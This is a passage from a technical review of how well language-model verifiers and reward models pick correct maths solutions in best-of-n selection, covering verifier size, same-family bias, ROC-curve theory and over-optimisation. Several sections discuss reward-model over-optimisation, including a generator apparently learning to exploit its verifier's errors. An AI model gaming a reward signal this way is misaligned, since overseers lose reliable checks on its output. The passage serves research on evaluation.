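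Majority voting was a harder baseline to beat. On GSM8K, only the two 70B judges in the table improved on it substantially, and only with fairly weak generators. On MATH, only SFR-Judge 70B made a substantial improvement, with small and medium-sized generators. When Llama-3.1-70B generated the GSM8K solutions, voting reached 96.8%, the two 8B judges reached 95.9% and 96.0%, and Skywork-Critic 70B reached 96.6%. The 8B judges' results agree with the LLaMA2 experiment of Wang and colleagues, in which a 7B verifier did worse than voting on a 70B generator's solutions. Skywork-Critic 70B's result shows that even a verifier as large as the generator may not beat voting.

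A ratio near 0.1 always means a small judge with a 70B or 72B generator, and a ratio near 10 always means a 70B judge with a small generator. The fitted line therefore can't show whether the ratio itself matters, or only the judge's size and the generator's strength.

The effect of size is easier to see among judges from the same family. Averaged over all tasks and generators, helpfulness rose from 0.035 to 0.171 between SFR-Judge 8B and 70B, and from 0.039 to 0.177 between Skywork-Critic 8B and 70B. Within each family, both versions started from Llama 3.1 models and had the same kind of judge training, so size is the most likely reason for the increase. The base model and the training evidently matter too, since a 12B SFR-Judge that started from a Mistral model scored only 0.013, below the 8B version, and a 70B judge from another developer scored 0.095.

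Standard tests of judges can hide the effect of size. On RewardBench, Skywork-Critic 8B is only 4 points less accurate than the 70B version. RewardBench pairs responses from different generators, and the JETTS paper suggests that judges can often pick the better one by its style. In best-of-n selection, all the candidates come from one generator and look much alike, so the judge has to find actual mistakes. A small judge will therefore probably do worse at best-of-n selection than a developer would expect from its RewardBench score.

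Some judges could rate each response separately from 1 to 5, which takes 10 judgments instead of 90 but lost most of the benefit. They scored responses too generously, and the most lenient gave all ten the same high score, so the choice among them was random. The size ratio also had much less effect on helpfulness with separate ratings.

JETTS also includes a task in which a small model outperformed the large judges. The judge guided the generator line by line, choosing which partial solutions to continue. A 7B process reward model trained for mathematics did best, with an average helpfulness of 0.195 across mathematics and programming, against 0.138 for the best 70B judge. This suggests that size matters less than training for the task. It doesn't show that the 7B model would also win at choosing finished solutions, because none of the general judges had been trained on partial ones.

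### Which errors verifiers miss

Normalized helpfulness combines two kinds of mistake: rejecting correct solutions and accepting wrong ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues measured them separately. They used 15 models as both generators and verifiers, for a total of 225 pairs, on 2,347 mathematics problems from eight benchmarks. Each verifier judged one solution at a time as correct or incorrect. They measured each problem's difficulty by the average solve rate of all 15 models.

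As problems became easier, verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of correct solutions (the true positive rate, or TPR). The share of incorrect solutions they rejected (the true negative rate, or TNR) showed no consistent trend.

The likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. A 3B generator got this right. GPT-4o, as the verifier, identified the six possible choices and the two favourable ones, but then gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution. The researchers found such a mistake in GPT-4o's own working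 for 39.1% of the correct solutions to hard problems that it rejected.

As generators got stronger, almost every verifier detected a smaller share of their errors, while the share of correct solutions it accepted (the TPR) rose only slightly. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Differences in problem difficulty can't easily explain this, because the comparison used only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution.

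Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that asks for the probability that the sum is even when Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The sum is even if both pick 2, which has probability 1/36, or if both pick odd primes, which has probability 25/36, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

- Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added in the case where one number is 2 and the other is odd. It concluded that an even sum was certain, contradicting its own earlier statement that this case gives an odd sum. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the solution.
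- GPT-4o forgot that both people could pick 2 and gave 25/36. Everything after that omission was consistent. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted the solution.

The verifier could thus solve the problem but missed the error in GPT-4o's solution. In a larger analysis consistent with this example, the researchers used another model to classify about 99,000 wrong solutions and found that stronger generators made fewer surface errors, such as contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes or a missing final answer. This also fits Cobbe and colleagues' suspicion that verifiers rely on coarse signs of quality, since signs such as these errors become rarer as the generator improves.

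Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys may account for some of the fall in detection. If the key is wrong, a sound solution counts as incorrect and the verifier is marked wrong for accepting it. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong generator's recorded errors, since it has fewer of them. Answer-key errors seem unlikely to explain the whole trend, because it also appears among the weaker generators.

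### What the fall in detection does to accuracy

The effect of the lower TNR depends on the generator's accuracy and the verifier's TPR. The table uses the formula for the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The two TNRs are Qwen2.5-72B's measured values, but the TPR of 0.90 and the generator accuracies of 50% and 80% are assumptions.

| Generator accuracy (%) | TNR | Correct among accepted (%) | Verification gain (points) |
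|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.68 | 74 | 24 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 52 | 2 |
| 80 | 0.68 | 92 | 12 |
| 80 | 0.17 | 81 | 1 |

If the verifier's true negative rate (TNR) stayed at 0.68, moving from the weaker generator to the stronger one would halve the gain, because there would be fewer errors to remove. The drop in TNR to 0.17 eliminates most of the remaining gain. The verifier then accepts 90% of correct solutions and 83% of wrong ones, so its approval is very weak evidence that a solution is correct.

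When GPT-4o verified solutions to 181 fairly easy problems, the gain from verification was largest for generators of weak to medium strength. Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before verification and by only 2.5 points after it. Across the full problem sets, verification usually closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. The weakest generators benefited less because verifiers rejected more of their correct solutions.

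As in Wang and colleagues' results, the generator's ability seems to matter more than its parameter count. Qwen2.5-72B missed most of the errors made by Qwen3-32B, which has less than half as many parameters.

### Where a better verifier helps

The verifier's own problem-solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured verification by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, where guessing scores 0.5. On problems with an average solve rate of 40–50%, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own solve rate (correlation above 0.9).

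On hard problems, with solve rates of 10–30%, balanced accuracy rose at first, then levelled off at around 0.65. In the 20–30% band, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. The researchers think that checking these problems reliably requires more ability than any of the tested models had. If so, a sufficiently strong verifier might get past the plateau.

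Solving ability no longer distinguished the verifiers on the easiest problems, where Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything but differed by about 0.1 in balanced accuracy. As in the example of the primes, a model that can solve a problem may still miss a plausible mistake in another model's solution.

Zhou and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B directly with GPT-4o as verifiers. The two provided nearly the same gain on very easy problems, on the hardest problems and on solutions from strong generators, because neither helped much in these cases. Their gains were at most about 10 points and often smaller. The similarity therefore doesn't show that a 7B verifier is good enough for a strong generator.

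The reasons differ. On easy problems, both verifiers accept nearly all the correct solutions and the generator makes few mistakes. On the hardest problems, neither verifier judges well. With a strong generator, both miss most of the errors, and a verifier could be clearly better at detecting them yet still improve the final accuracy very little. With the values assumed above for the 80% generator, raising the TNR from 0.17 to 0.30 would increase the gain only from about 1 point to 4.

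On problems that were hard but not among the very hardest, GPT-4o was substantially better than the 7B model. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the verifiers' balanced accuracy on a sample of problems with known answers, and using the smaller one if the difference is small. This is a sensible way to save compute, but a developer should also check that the smaller verifier does better than using no verifier. The gains above are relative to one randomly chosen solution, so a gain of a few points may still be less than majority voting would give.

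The team ran several checks on their main findings:

- Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their thinking mode, write much longer chains of reasoning before giving a verdict. They too accepted more correct solutions on easier problems and detected fewer errors from stronger generators. Unlike the other verifiers, they also detected more errors as problems became easier, and their decline with stronger generators looks less severe.
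- Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, showed the same two trends in mathematics.
- The trends also held under two other prompts with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, including one that told it to solve the problem before judging the solution.

These checks make it unlikely that the pattern comes from short verdicts, the use of a single prompt or the limited size of the original verifiers. They don't show how large the effect would be for today's best generators, which are far stronger than any in the survey.

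### Verifiers from the same family

The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 may overstate the effect of the generator's strength, because Alibaba developed both Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B, while Meta developed Llama-3.1-8B. A verifier might be especially likely to miss a related model's mistakes. Relatedness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zhou and colleagues found the same decline with verifiers from other developers.

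Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied relatedness directly by comparing how models judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family and those of models in other families. The study included 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of these, 21 had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions or reasons at length. The nine datasets were GSM8K, AIME and seven others covering logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. Most results are averages over all nine.

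The main measure was the verification gain for a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution. In tests on 144 generator-verifier pairs with up to ten attempts per problem, it predicted the actual improvement well, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

Gains were largest when the verifier and generator came from different model families, and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. Models that were better at solving problems didn't gain more from checking their own work. They accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions produced by themselves and other models in their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

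Larger verifiers consistently rejected fewer correct solutions, but didn't reliably accept fewer wrong ones. In some families, larger verifiers accepted a greater share of wrong solutions, as happened when DeepSeek models judged other DeepSeek models. Choosing a larger verifier from the generator's own family may therefore raise the true positive rate but lower the true negative rate.

An invented example shows how a smaller verifier could do better than a larger one. Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct. Each verifier solves the problems itself and accepts a solution if the answers match. A large verifier from the generator's family accepts 63 of the correct solutions, but also accepts 15 of the 30 wrong ones because it makes the same mistakes. A smaller, unrelated verifier is a weaker solver and accepts only 56 correct solutions, but it shares the generator's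 mistake on only 5 of the wrong ones.

| Verifier | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Correct among accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, same family | 63 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 81 |
| Smaller, unrelated | 56 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 92 |

The small verifier rejects more correct solutions, but this matters little when the generator can produce more. The same reasoning applies to ensembles of verifiers, where shared errors limit the benefit of adding members.

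Lu and colleagues measured how similar the models' solutions were by converting them into numerical vectors with a separate model that represents the meaning of text, then comparing the vectors for each generator-verifier pair. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions resembled their own. In the 108 pairs from different families, greater similarity was also associated with a smaller verification gain. A second measure, based on the probability each verifier assigned to the generator's text, showed similar trends.

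The correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the missed errors. Two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are right, and strong generators make fewer mistakes, which are also harder to spot. Some of the apparent effect of similarity could therefore come from generator strength, whose effect Zhou and colleagues measured. Separating the two would require comparing generators that are equally accurate but differ in how closely they resemble the verifier.

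Lu and colleagues suggest another reason for the small gains from self-verification, which is that a model that already checks its work while solving may have little left to find on a second pass. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found at least one in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the stronger reasoning models, also gained least from checking themselves. This fits the explanation, though a phrase search doesn't show whether the model found any errors.

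Lu and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen models and found that reasoning training widened the difference between self-verification and verification of other families. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from self-verification, but they became better at verifying other families' solutions. The effect was stronger for Qwen3, whose problem-solving accuracy had also improved much more.

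Some of the cross-family pairs in the study consist of related models. The DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own reasoning model, yet they count as a separate family. Raw and post-trained versions of the same model also count as different families. The advantage of a truly unrelated verifier may therefore be larger than the reported averages.

In the survey, the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and AIME were among the tasks with the largest verification gains, along with Sudoku and a logic puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Gains were smaller on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. AIME was something of an outlier, possibly because some of the models had seen similar problems in training.

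### What size stands for in a survey

A survey can show that one existing model is a better verifier than another, but rarely why, because models of different sizes often also differ in training data and release date. Qwen3-32B, for example, was a better solver on hard problems than the older, larger Qwen2.5-72B. OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4o, the strong verifier in the comparison with the 7B model, so any size ratio involving it is a guess. Zhou and colleagues assumed 100 billion active parameters to estimate its compute.

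Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, came closer to isolating the verifier's contribution by changing only the verifier and keeping the candidates, the prompt and the selection rule fixed. Generators with 4, 7 and 12 billion parameters each wrote four solutions per problem. When the answers disagreed, either the generator itself or gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, judged the distinct candidates without being shown how many votes each had.

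The main procedure required the verifier to quote the facts each solution relied on and check them one by one. The researchers also let gpt-oss-120b judge the candidates freely. The table gives accuracies in percent on problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Only the 4B and 12B models generated solutions for MATH-500 and JEEBench.

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
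|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Generator, structured check | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured check | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, free judgment | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Pass@4 | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

Under the same structured check, the generators did worse than voting on all three sets, while gpt-oss-120b did better than voting on all three. The generators' loss on JEEBench was not statistically significant. Free judgment closed most of the gap to pass@4. The structured check was meant to improve the verdicts, but it made the verifier reject too many correct solutions, especially on harder problems.

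Agrawal and colleagues explain the contrast with a ratio that applies to a verifier of any size. It is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts divided by the share of wrong ones it accepts, or TPR/(1 − TNR). An acceptance should raise the odds that a solution is correct by this factor. On the GSM8K problems they used for development, a candidate with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time and one with a single vote 9.7%. The odds therefore favour the majority answer by about 32 to 1, and the verifier's ratio must exceed that to justify overturning the majority on an acceptance alone. The ratio was 1.6 when the generators checked their own work and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b.

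By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B had a ratio of about 2.8 on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 1.1 on Qwen3-32B's, if its TPR was 0.90 for both. The threshold depends on the generator and the problems, but ratios this low would be enough only when the vote was nearly tied. This may be why so many judges in JETTS improved on the greedy response without beating the vote.

Half the problems in the experiment were altered versions of existing ones, and gpt-oss-120b had helped to screen them, so it had already solved all of them. On the unaltered half, the structured check still beat voting by 2.8 to 6.7 points. The researchers didn't test gpt-oss-120b alone on those problems, so its success may reflect its ability to solve them more than its ability to check solutions.

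gpt-oss-120b differs from the generators in family, total size and reasoning training, and Agrawal and colleagues say they can't tell which of these differences made it the better verifier. They plan to vary the verifier's size within one family. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters in total, roughly 10 to 30 times as many as the generators, but it uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token, fewer than the 7B and 12B generators use.

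## Why verifier errors matter more as selection gets harder

True positive and true negative rates describe how a verifier scores typical solutions, but best-of-n selection returns only the highest-scoring candidate, so it depends on how the verifier scores unusual ones. The winner usually comes from about the top third of the generator's solutions, as ranked by the verifier, when there are 4 candidates, and from the top 1% when there are 256. A verifier that badly overrates one wrong solution in a hundred will therefore do little harm with 4 candidates but may spoil the selection with 256. This means a verifier large enough for a few candidates may be too small for hundreds.

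### An accurate verifier that fails at 256 candidates

The table shows how two invented verifiers would score the same 1,000 solutions to a problem that the generator solves 30% of the time. Each verifier gives every solution a low, high or top score.

| Score | A: correct | A: wrong | B: correct | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 8 | 19 | 1 |
| High | 268 | 62 | 191 | 139 |
| Low | 30 | 630 | 90 | 560 |

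If a high or top score counts as acceptance, A judges 900 solutions correctly and B judges 770. A is better at recognising both correct and wrong solutions. But eight of A's ten top-scoring solutions are wrong, compared with one of B's 20.

Iyengar gives a formula for the accuracy of best-of-n in such cases. Let R(b) be the share of solutions that score b or lower, R(b−1) the share that score lower than b, and q(b) the share of correct solutions among those that score exactly b. The best of n independent candidates has score b with probability R(b)ⁿ − R(b−1)ⁿ. If the system breaks ties at random, its accuracy is the sum of

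(R(b)ⁿ − R(b−1)ⁿ) · q(b)

over all the scores. With A and 4 candidates, a top-scoring solution turns up only 4% of the time. With 256 it turns up 92% of the time, and it is correct only one time in five.

| Accuracy (%) | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 30 | 64 | 72 | 52 | 25 |
| Verifier B | 30 | 53 | 68 | 85 | 95 |
| Pass@n | 30 | 76 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |

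Verifier A leads by 11 points at n = 4 but trails by 70 at n = 256, where it does worse than choosing at random. A developer could easily miss the flaw, because among 100 labelled solutions A would give about one top score on average, with a 37% chance of giving none.

### What the ROC curve determines

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a verifier's true positive rate T(F) against its false positive rate F (the share of wrong solutions it accepts, or 1 − TNR) as the acceptance threshold varies. The strictest thresholds lie near the origin, where the verifier accepts almost nothing.

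Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that best-of-n accuracy on a single problem depends only on this curve and the generator's solve rate p. For two or more candidates,

accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF,

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

The integral comes from counting the ways selection can fail, which happens when a wrong solution scores highest. Any of the n candidates could be that solution, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a share F of wrong solutions score higher than this one, another random candidate scores lower with probability ψ(F). All n − 1 others must score lower, so ψ(F) is raised to the power n − 1. The integral averages over how high the wrong solution might score.

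With two candidates, accuracy depends on the whole curve. It equals p² + 2p(1 − p)·AUC, where AUC is the area under the curve, or the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one. A has an AUC of 0.90 and B has an AUC of 0.76, so their accuracies are 47% and 41%.

As n grows, ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ shrinks towards zero except where F is very small, so the part of the curve near the origin increasingly decides the result. If the curve starts at the origin with slope s, accuracy tends to

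s·p / (s·p + 1 − p).

The odds that the returned answer is correct approach the generator's odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the slope s. This slope is the ratio TPR/(1 − TNR) that Agrawal and colleagues used to decide when to overrule a vote, but measured only among the very highest scores. It is 0.58 for A and 44 for B, so A's accuracy approaches 20% and B's approaches 95%.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that accuracy can't fall as n grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the threshold becomes more lenient. B's curve is concave. A's slope rises from 0.58 among the top scores to about 10 among the high ones, so a high score from A is much better evidence of correctness than a top score. On a single problem with right and wrong answers, over-optimisation can occur only if some lower score is better evidence of correctness than a higher one, as it is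 with A.

A test with few candidates can't rule out such a reversal. Suppose a verifier's accuracy tends to some limit below 100%. Dorner and colleagues proved that one can construct two other verifiers that match its accuracy as closely as desired up to any chosen n, after which one tends to 0% and the other to 100%. If the accuracy curve is known to be concave, accuracy can't decline, but small tests still give no useful upper bound on accuracy at larger n.

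This is a worst-case result, and extrapolation sometimes works over short ranges. Iyengar fitted a power law to two to six attempts per task on a software benchmark and extended it to 16. The extrapolated accuracy of top-score selection was off by 1.6 points on average. With a simulated accept-or-reject verifier on mathematics and programming problems, a power law fitted to 32 samples and extended to 8,192 was off by 7.6 points.

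Rejection sampling, which generates solutions until one scores above a fixed threshold, can save some compute. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the verifier's ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. But both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows, so rejection sampling doesn't correct the verifier's errors among the highest-scoring solutions.

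### Competition between the tails

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest score among the correct candidates and the highest among the wrong ones. Their main example assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The means therefore matter most when n is small, but the distribution with the larger spread eventually has the higher maximum. This gives four patterns as n grows.

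| | Correct scores have the larger spread | Wrong scores have the larger spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores have the higher mean | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Wrong scores have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

Even when an imperfect verifier eventually selects correct solutions as n grows, the failure rate falls only as a power of n, rather than exponentially as it does with a perfect selector.

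In the rise-then-fall case, with subscripts c for correct and w for wrong, the wrong solutions catch up at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

For example, when a 1.7B reward model scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems, correct solutions had a mean score of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.38, while wrong ones had a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 2.30. These values put the crossing a little below n = 300. But they are averages over many problems, and the exponential makes n* very sensitive to small changes in them, so the crossing on any one problem could be far from 300.

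Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, covering school mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct solutions had a higher mean score than wrong ones in 89% of cases. In 71%, correct solutions had the higher mean but the wrong solutions' scores were more spread out. If scores were normally distributed, accuracy in those cases would eventually fall as more solutions are sampled.

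Overall accuracy often kept rising up to 8,192 candidates, so the crossing may lie beyond that point for many problems. The scores are also often lopsided. In the GSM8K example, the wrong solutions' scores have a longer tail on the low side, so much of the extra spread comes from solutions that scored too low to be selected. The normal model probably exaggerates how often more sampling does harm.

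The researchers also used the formula to decide when to stop sampling, without knowing which solutions are correct. Their program fits two normal distributions to the scores so far, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct solutions, and stops once n passes the estimated crossing. With a budget of 8,192 candidates, this reduced the number of samples by 21–32% for four reward models and changed overall accuracy by less than a point.

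### How much data a verifier needs

Learning theory offers an argument for small verifiers. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study verifiers that read a solution step by step and report the first faulty step. Let H be the set of verifiers that training could produce, and suppose that one of them is perfect. They proved that

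(1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

labelled solutions are enough to learn a verifier with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. When H is infinite, a measure of its flexibility called the VC dimension takes the place of ln|H|, multiplied by the logarithm of the longest solution's length.

A model with P parameters of b bits each can take at most 2^(bP) forms, so ln|H| grows in proportion to P. The amount of data that the bound guarantees is enough therefore grows about tenfold when the verifier has ten times the parameters, but language models need far less. For a 7B verifier with 16-bit parameters and a 10% error rate, the bound is hundreds of billions of labelled solutions, while Wang and colleagues trained theirs on about 170,000 for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. A small H is also less likely to contain a perfect verifier, and in the GPT-3 experiments the larger verifiers needed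 less data.

The factor 1/ε is more relevant to best-of-n. If a verifier misjudges a fraction ε of solutions, the chance of at least one error among n candidates is at most nε. To keep this bound at 5%, ε must be 1/80 with 4 candidates and 1/5,120 with 256, so the amount of data in the formula grows 64-fold. A real system could need less data, since many errors don't change which candidate wins.

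The guarantee also assumes that new solutions come from the same distribution as the training solutions. Balcan and colleagues point out that this fails when a generator keeps replacing a rejected step until the verifier accepts. They therefore define a stricter goal, that on most problems the verifier accepts no faulty solution at all. The data requirement still grows with ln|H| if each training problem has only a few reference solutions and the training data includes all of them. But it can grow with |H| itself if problems have many correct solutions, the training data shows only one of them at random, and the verifier must accept most of them. Without further assumptions, that would be far too much data for a language model.

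None of these theorems sets a minimum verifier size relative to the generator. The ROC results depend on the generator only through its solve rate and the scores its solutions receive. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also analyses selection in terms of the generator's coverage and the verifier's ROC curve. The learning bounds depend on the set of possible verifiers. Balcan and colleagues describe problems for which checking solutions is computationally easy but generating them may not be. So in principle a verifier can be far smaller than its generator, but experiments have to establish whether real small verifiers rank the highest-scoring solutions well enough.

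### Verifier size under heavier selection

In early work, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their 6B verifier rose as it chose among more candidates per problem, up to 400, and then fell. They suggested that a wider search eventually finds "adversarial" solutions that fool the verifier.

One of their printed samples may be such a case. Jeff and Brad divide $100, Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the question is how much Jeff gets. In the solution the 6B verifier ranked first among 100 candidates, Brad gets $100 and Jeff therefore gets $400. The arithmetic is right, but the answer is four times the money available. The 175B verifier, choosing among a 175B generator's solutions, picked one with the correct answer, $80. The 6B generator may never have produced a correct solution to this problem, in which case no verifier could have helped.

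Cobbe and colleagues found that taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions was more accurate than returning only the top-ranked one. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. This probably works because a wrong solution with an unusually high score has few others near the top that share its answer.

In the LLaMA2 experiments of Wang and colleagues, accuracy with 70B reward models rose as the number of candidates increased towards 256, while accuracy with 7B reward models tended to fall. Each reward model judged a generator of its own size, so the size ratio was always 1 and can't explain the difference. The verifier's absolute size might explain it, but the 70B generator also solved more of the problems, which gave its verifier more correct solutions to find.

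Dorner and colleagues avoided this confusion by keeping the generator fixed. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the solutions, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B scored them from 0 to 10, using the average of five ratings. On GSM8K, the two verifiers were equally accurate with few samples, but the 32B verifier was clearly better with more. A comparison at small n would have suggested that the extra 28 billion parameters made no difference. Even the smaller verifier was more than twice the generator's size, so the experiment doesn't show how well a verifier smaller than its generator would perform.

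Yano and colleagues tested smaller reward models and had them select from many more candidates. The table gives percent accuracy across all problems and generators.

| Reward model | n = 32 | n = 512 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 32.6 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Skywork, 4B | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Skywork, 8B | 33.5 | 37.3 | 39.5 |
| Allen Institute for AI, 8B | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 |

The 8B Skywork model's lead over the 1.7B model grew from less than 1 point to just over 2, which is what we would expect from the tail argument if larger models make fewer extreme errors. The 4B model's lead shrank almost to nothing, so the trend isn't smooth. Training mattered at least as much as size. The Allen Institute's 8B model started about a point behind the 1.7B Skywork model and finished 3 points behind.

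These averages hide large declines on some problems. For each reward model, Yano and colleagues isolated the cases in which over-optimisation occurred. Between n = 32 and n = 8,192, accuracy in those cases fell from 15.8% to 3.7% with the 1.7B Skywork model and from 15.7% to 4.9% with the 8B one. Choosing cases this way guarantees a fall, but the size of the fall shows that the larger model still made serious errors in scoring its top-ranked answers.

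Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) covered a much wider range of sizes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a 6B reward model's scores as the true scores and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. As they selected harder with a small reward model, the true score rose at first and then levelled off or fell. It peaked higher with larger reward models. For best-of-n, the gain in true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n). The coefficients α and β changed smoothly with the reward model's size.

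They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a 12-million-parameter reward model for both. The larger policy gained less from selection, but its true score peaked after about the same amount of selection. This suggests that a larger generator doesn't necessarily cause over-optimisation sooner. The tasks were general instructions rather than mathematics, and the "true" judge was also a model, so the result may not apply to problems with exact answers.

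Some verifier errors are harder to undo when the verifier guides generation. Verifier-guided search scores partial solutions and continues only the most promising, so a verifier that underrates a sound beginning also eliminates every solution that would have followed from it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that such search beat ordinary repeated sampling when samples were few but fell behind when they were many, on GSM8K and MATH with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes a similar problem, in which seemingly harmless verifier errors build up during generation until the result fails. In these cases, a small verifier may be better at choosing among finished solutions than at guiding the search.

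### When the generator improves

A better generator raises p, which helps selection, but the verifier may also give its wrong solutions higher scores. Iyengar examined the second effect with 19 reward models on MATH500. At a fixed acceptance threshold, 16 of them accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-70B than from Llama-3.1-8B. When he instead set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct solutions passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted a larger share of the 70B model's wrong solutions, about as many as expected by chance.

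These reward models seem to have given the stronger generator's solutions higher scores, whether right or wrong. A uniform increase changes which solutions pass a fixed threshold, but it doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of one generator's candidates. Zhou and colleagues measured the decline in error detection with accept-or-reject verdicts, so it may overstate the harm to selection by score. But a threshold that passes 90% of correct solutions gives little information about the highest scores, which decide the result when n is large.

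Training a generator on a verifier's scores is also a form of selection. Dorner and colleagues considered reinforcement learning in which a solution earns a reward if its score passes a threshold, with a penalty for departing from the original generator. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy samples as the original generator would if every solution the verifier rejected were discarded. Its accuracy is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, just as with rejection sampling. Applying the same threshold to this policy's solutions would change nothing, because they all pass already. Ranking them by score could still help, because the reward didn't depend on how far a score exceeded the threshold.

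Real training stops well short of this. But when Wang and colleagues trained a 7B generator on the scores of a 7B process reward model, the reward model fell behind majority voting on MATH500, a swing of 3.4 points.

The generator may have become too strong for a 7B verifier, or it may have learned to exploit the process reward model that scored its solutions during training. Wang and colleagues also tested a 7B outcome reward model, which supplied none of the scores used in this training run. It went from 1.3 points ahead of the vote to 1.0 behind, a change about two-thirds as large as the process reward model's. Exploiting the process reward model's particular errors is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline. However, both verifiers came from the same base model and learned from the same solutions, so they may share errors that the generator learned to exploit.

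Much of the change also came from the vote, which improved by 7.2 points while the process reward model's choices improved by 3.8. The verifier chose more correct answers than before, but the generator had improved faster. Wang and colleagues suggested repeating the process in rounds but left that for future work.

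## Very small verifiers trained for one task

Most of the verifiers in the experiments above were language models with billions of parameters. Several groups have trained verifiers hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the generator, each for a narrow task such as school mathematics. The earlier ones read the solution as text. The newest and smallest, such as the 2-million-parameter verifier in Li and Zhu's *HSRM* (2026), take their input from the generator's computation, which makes their effective size harder to determine.

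### Verifiers that read the text

An early example is DiVeRSe, which Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft text encoder with roughly 0.4 billion parameters, as an outcome reward model on solutions to 1,000 questions. An OpenAI model wrote 100 solutions to each question, 20 from each of five prompts, and the system weighted each solution's vote by its verifier score.

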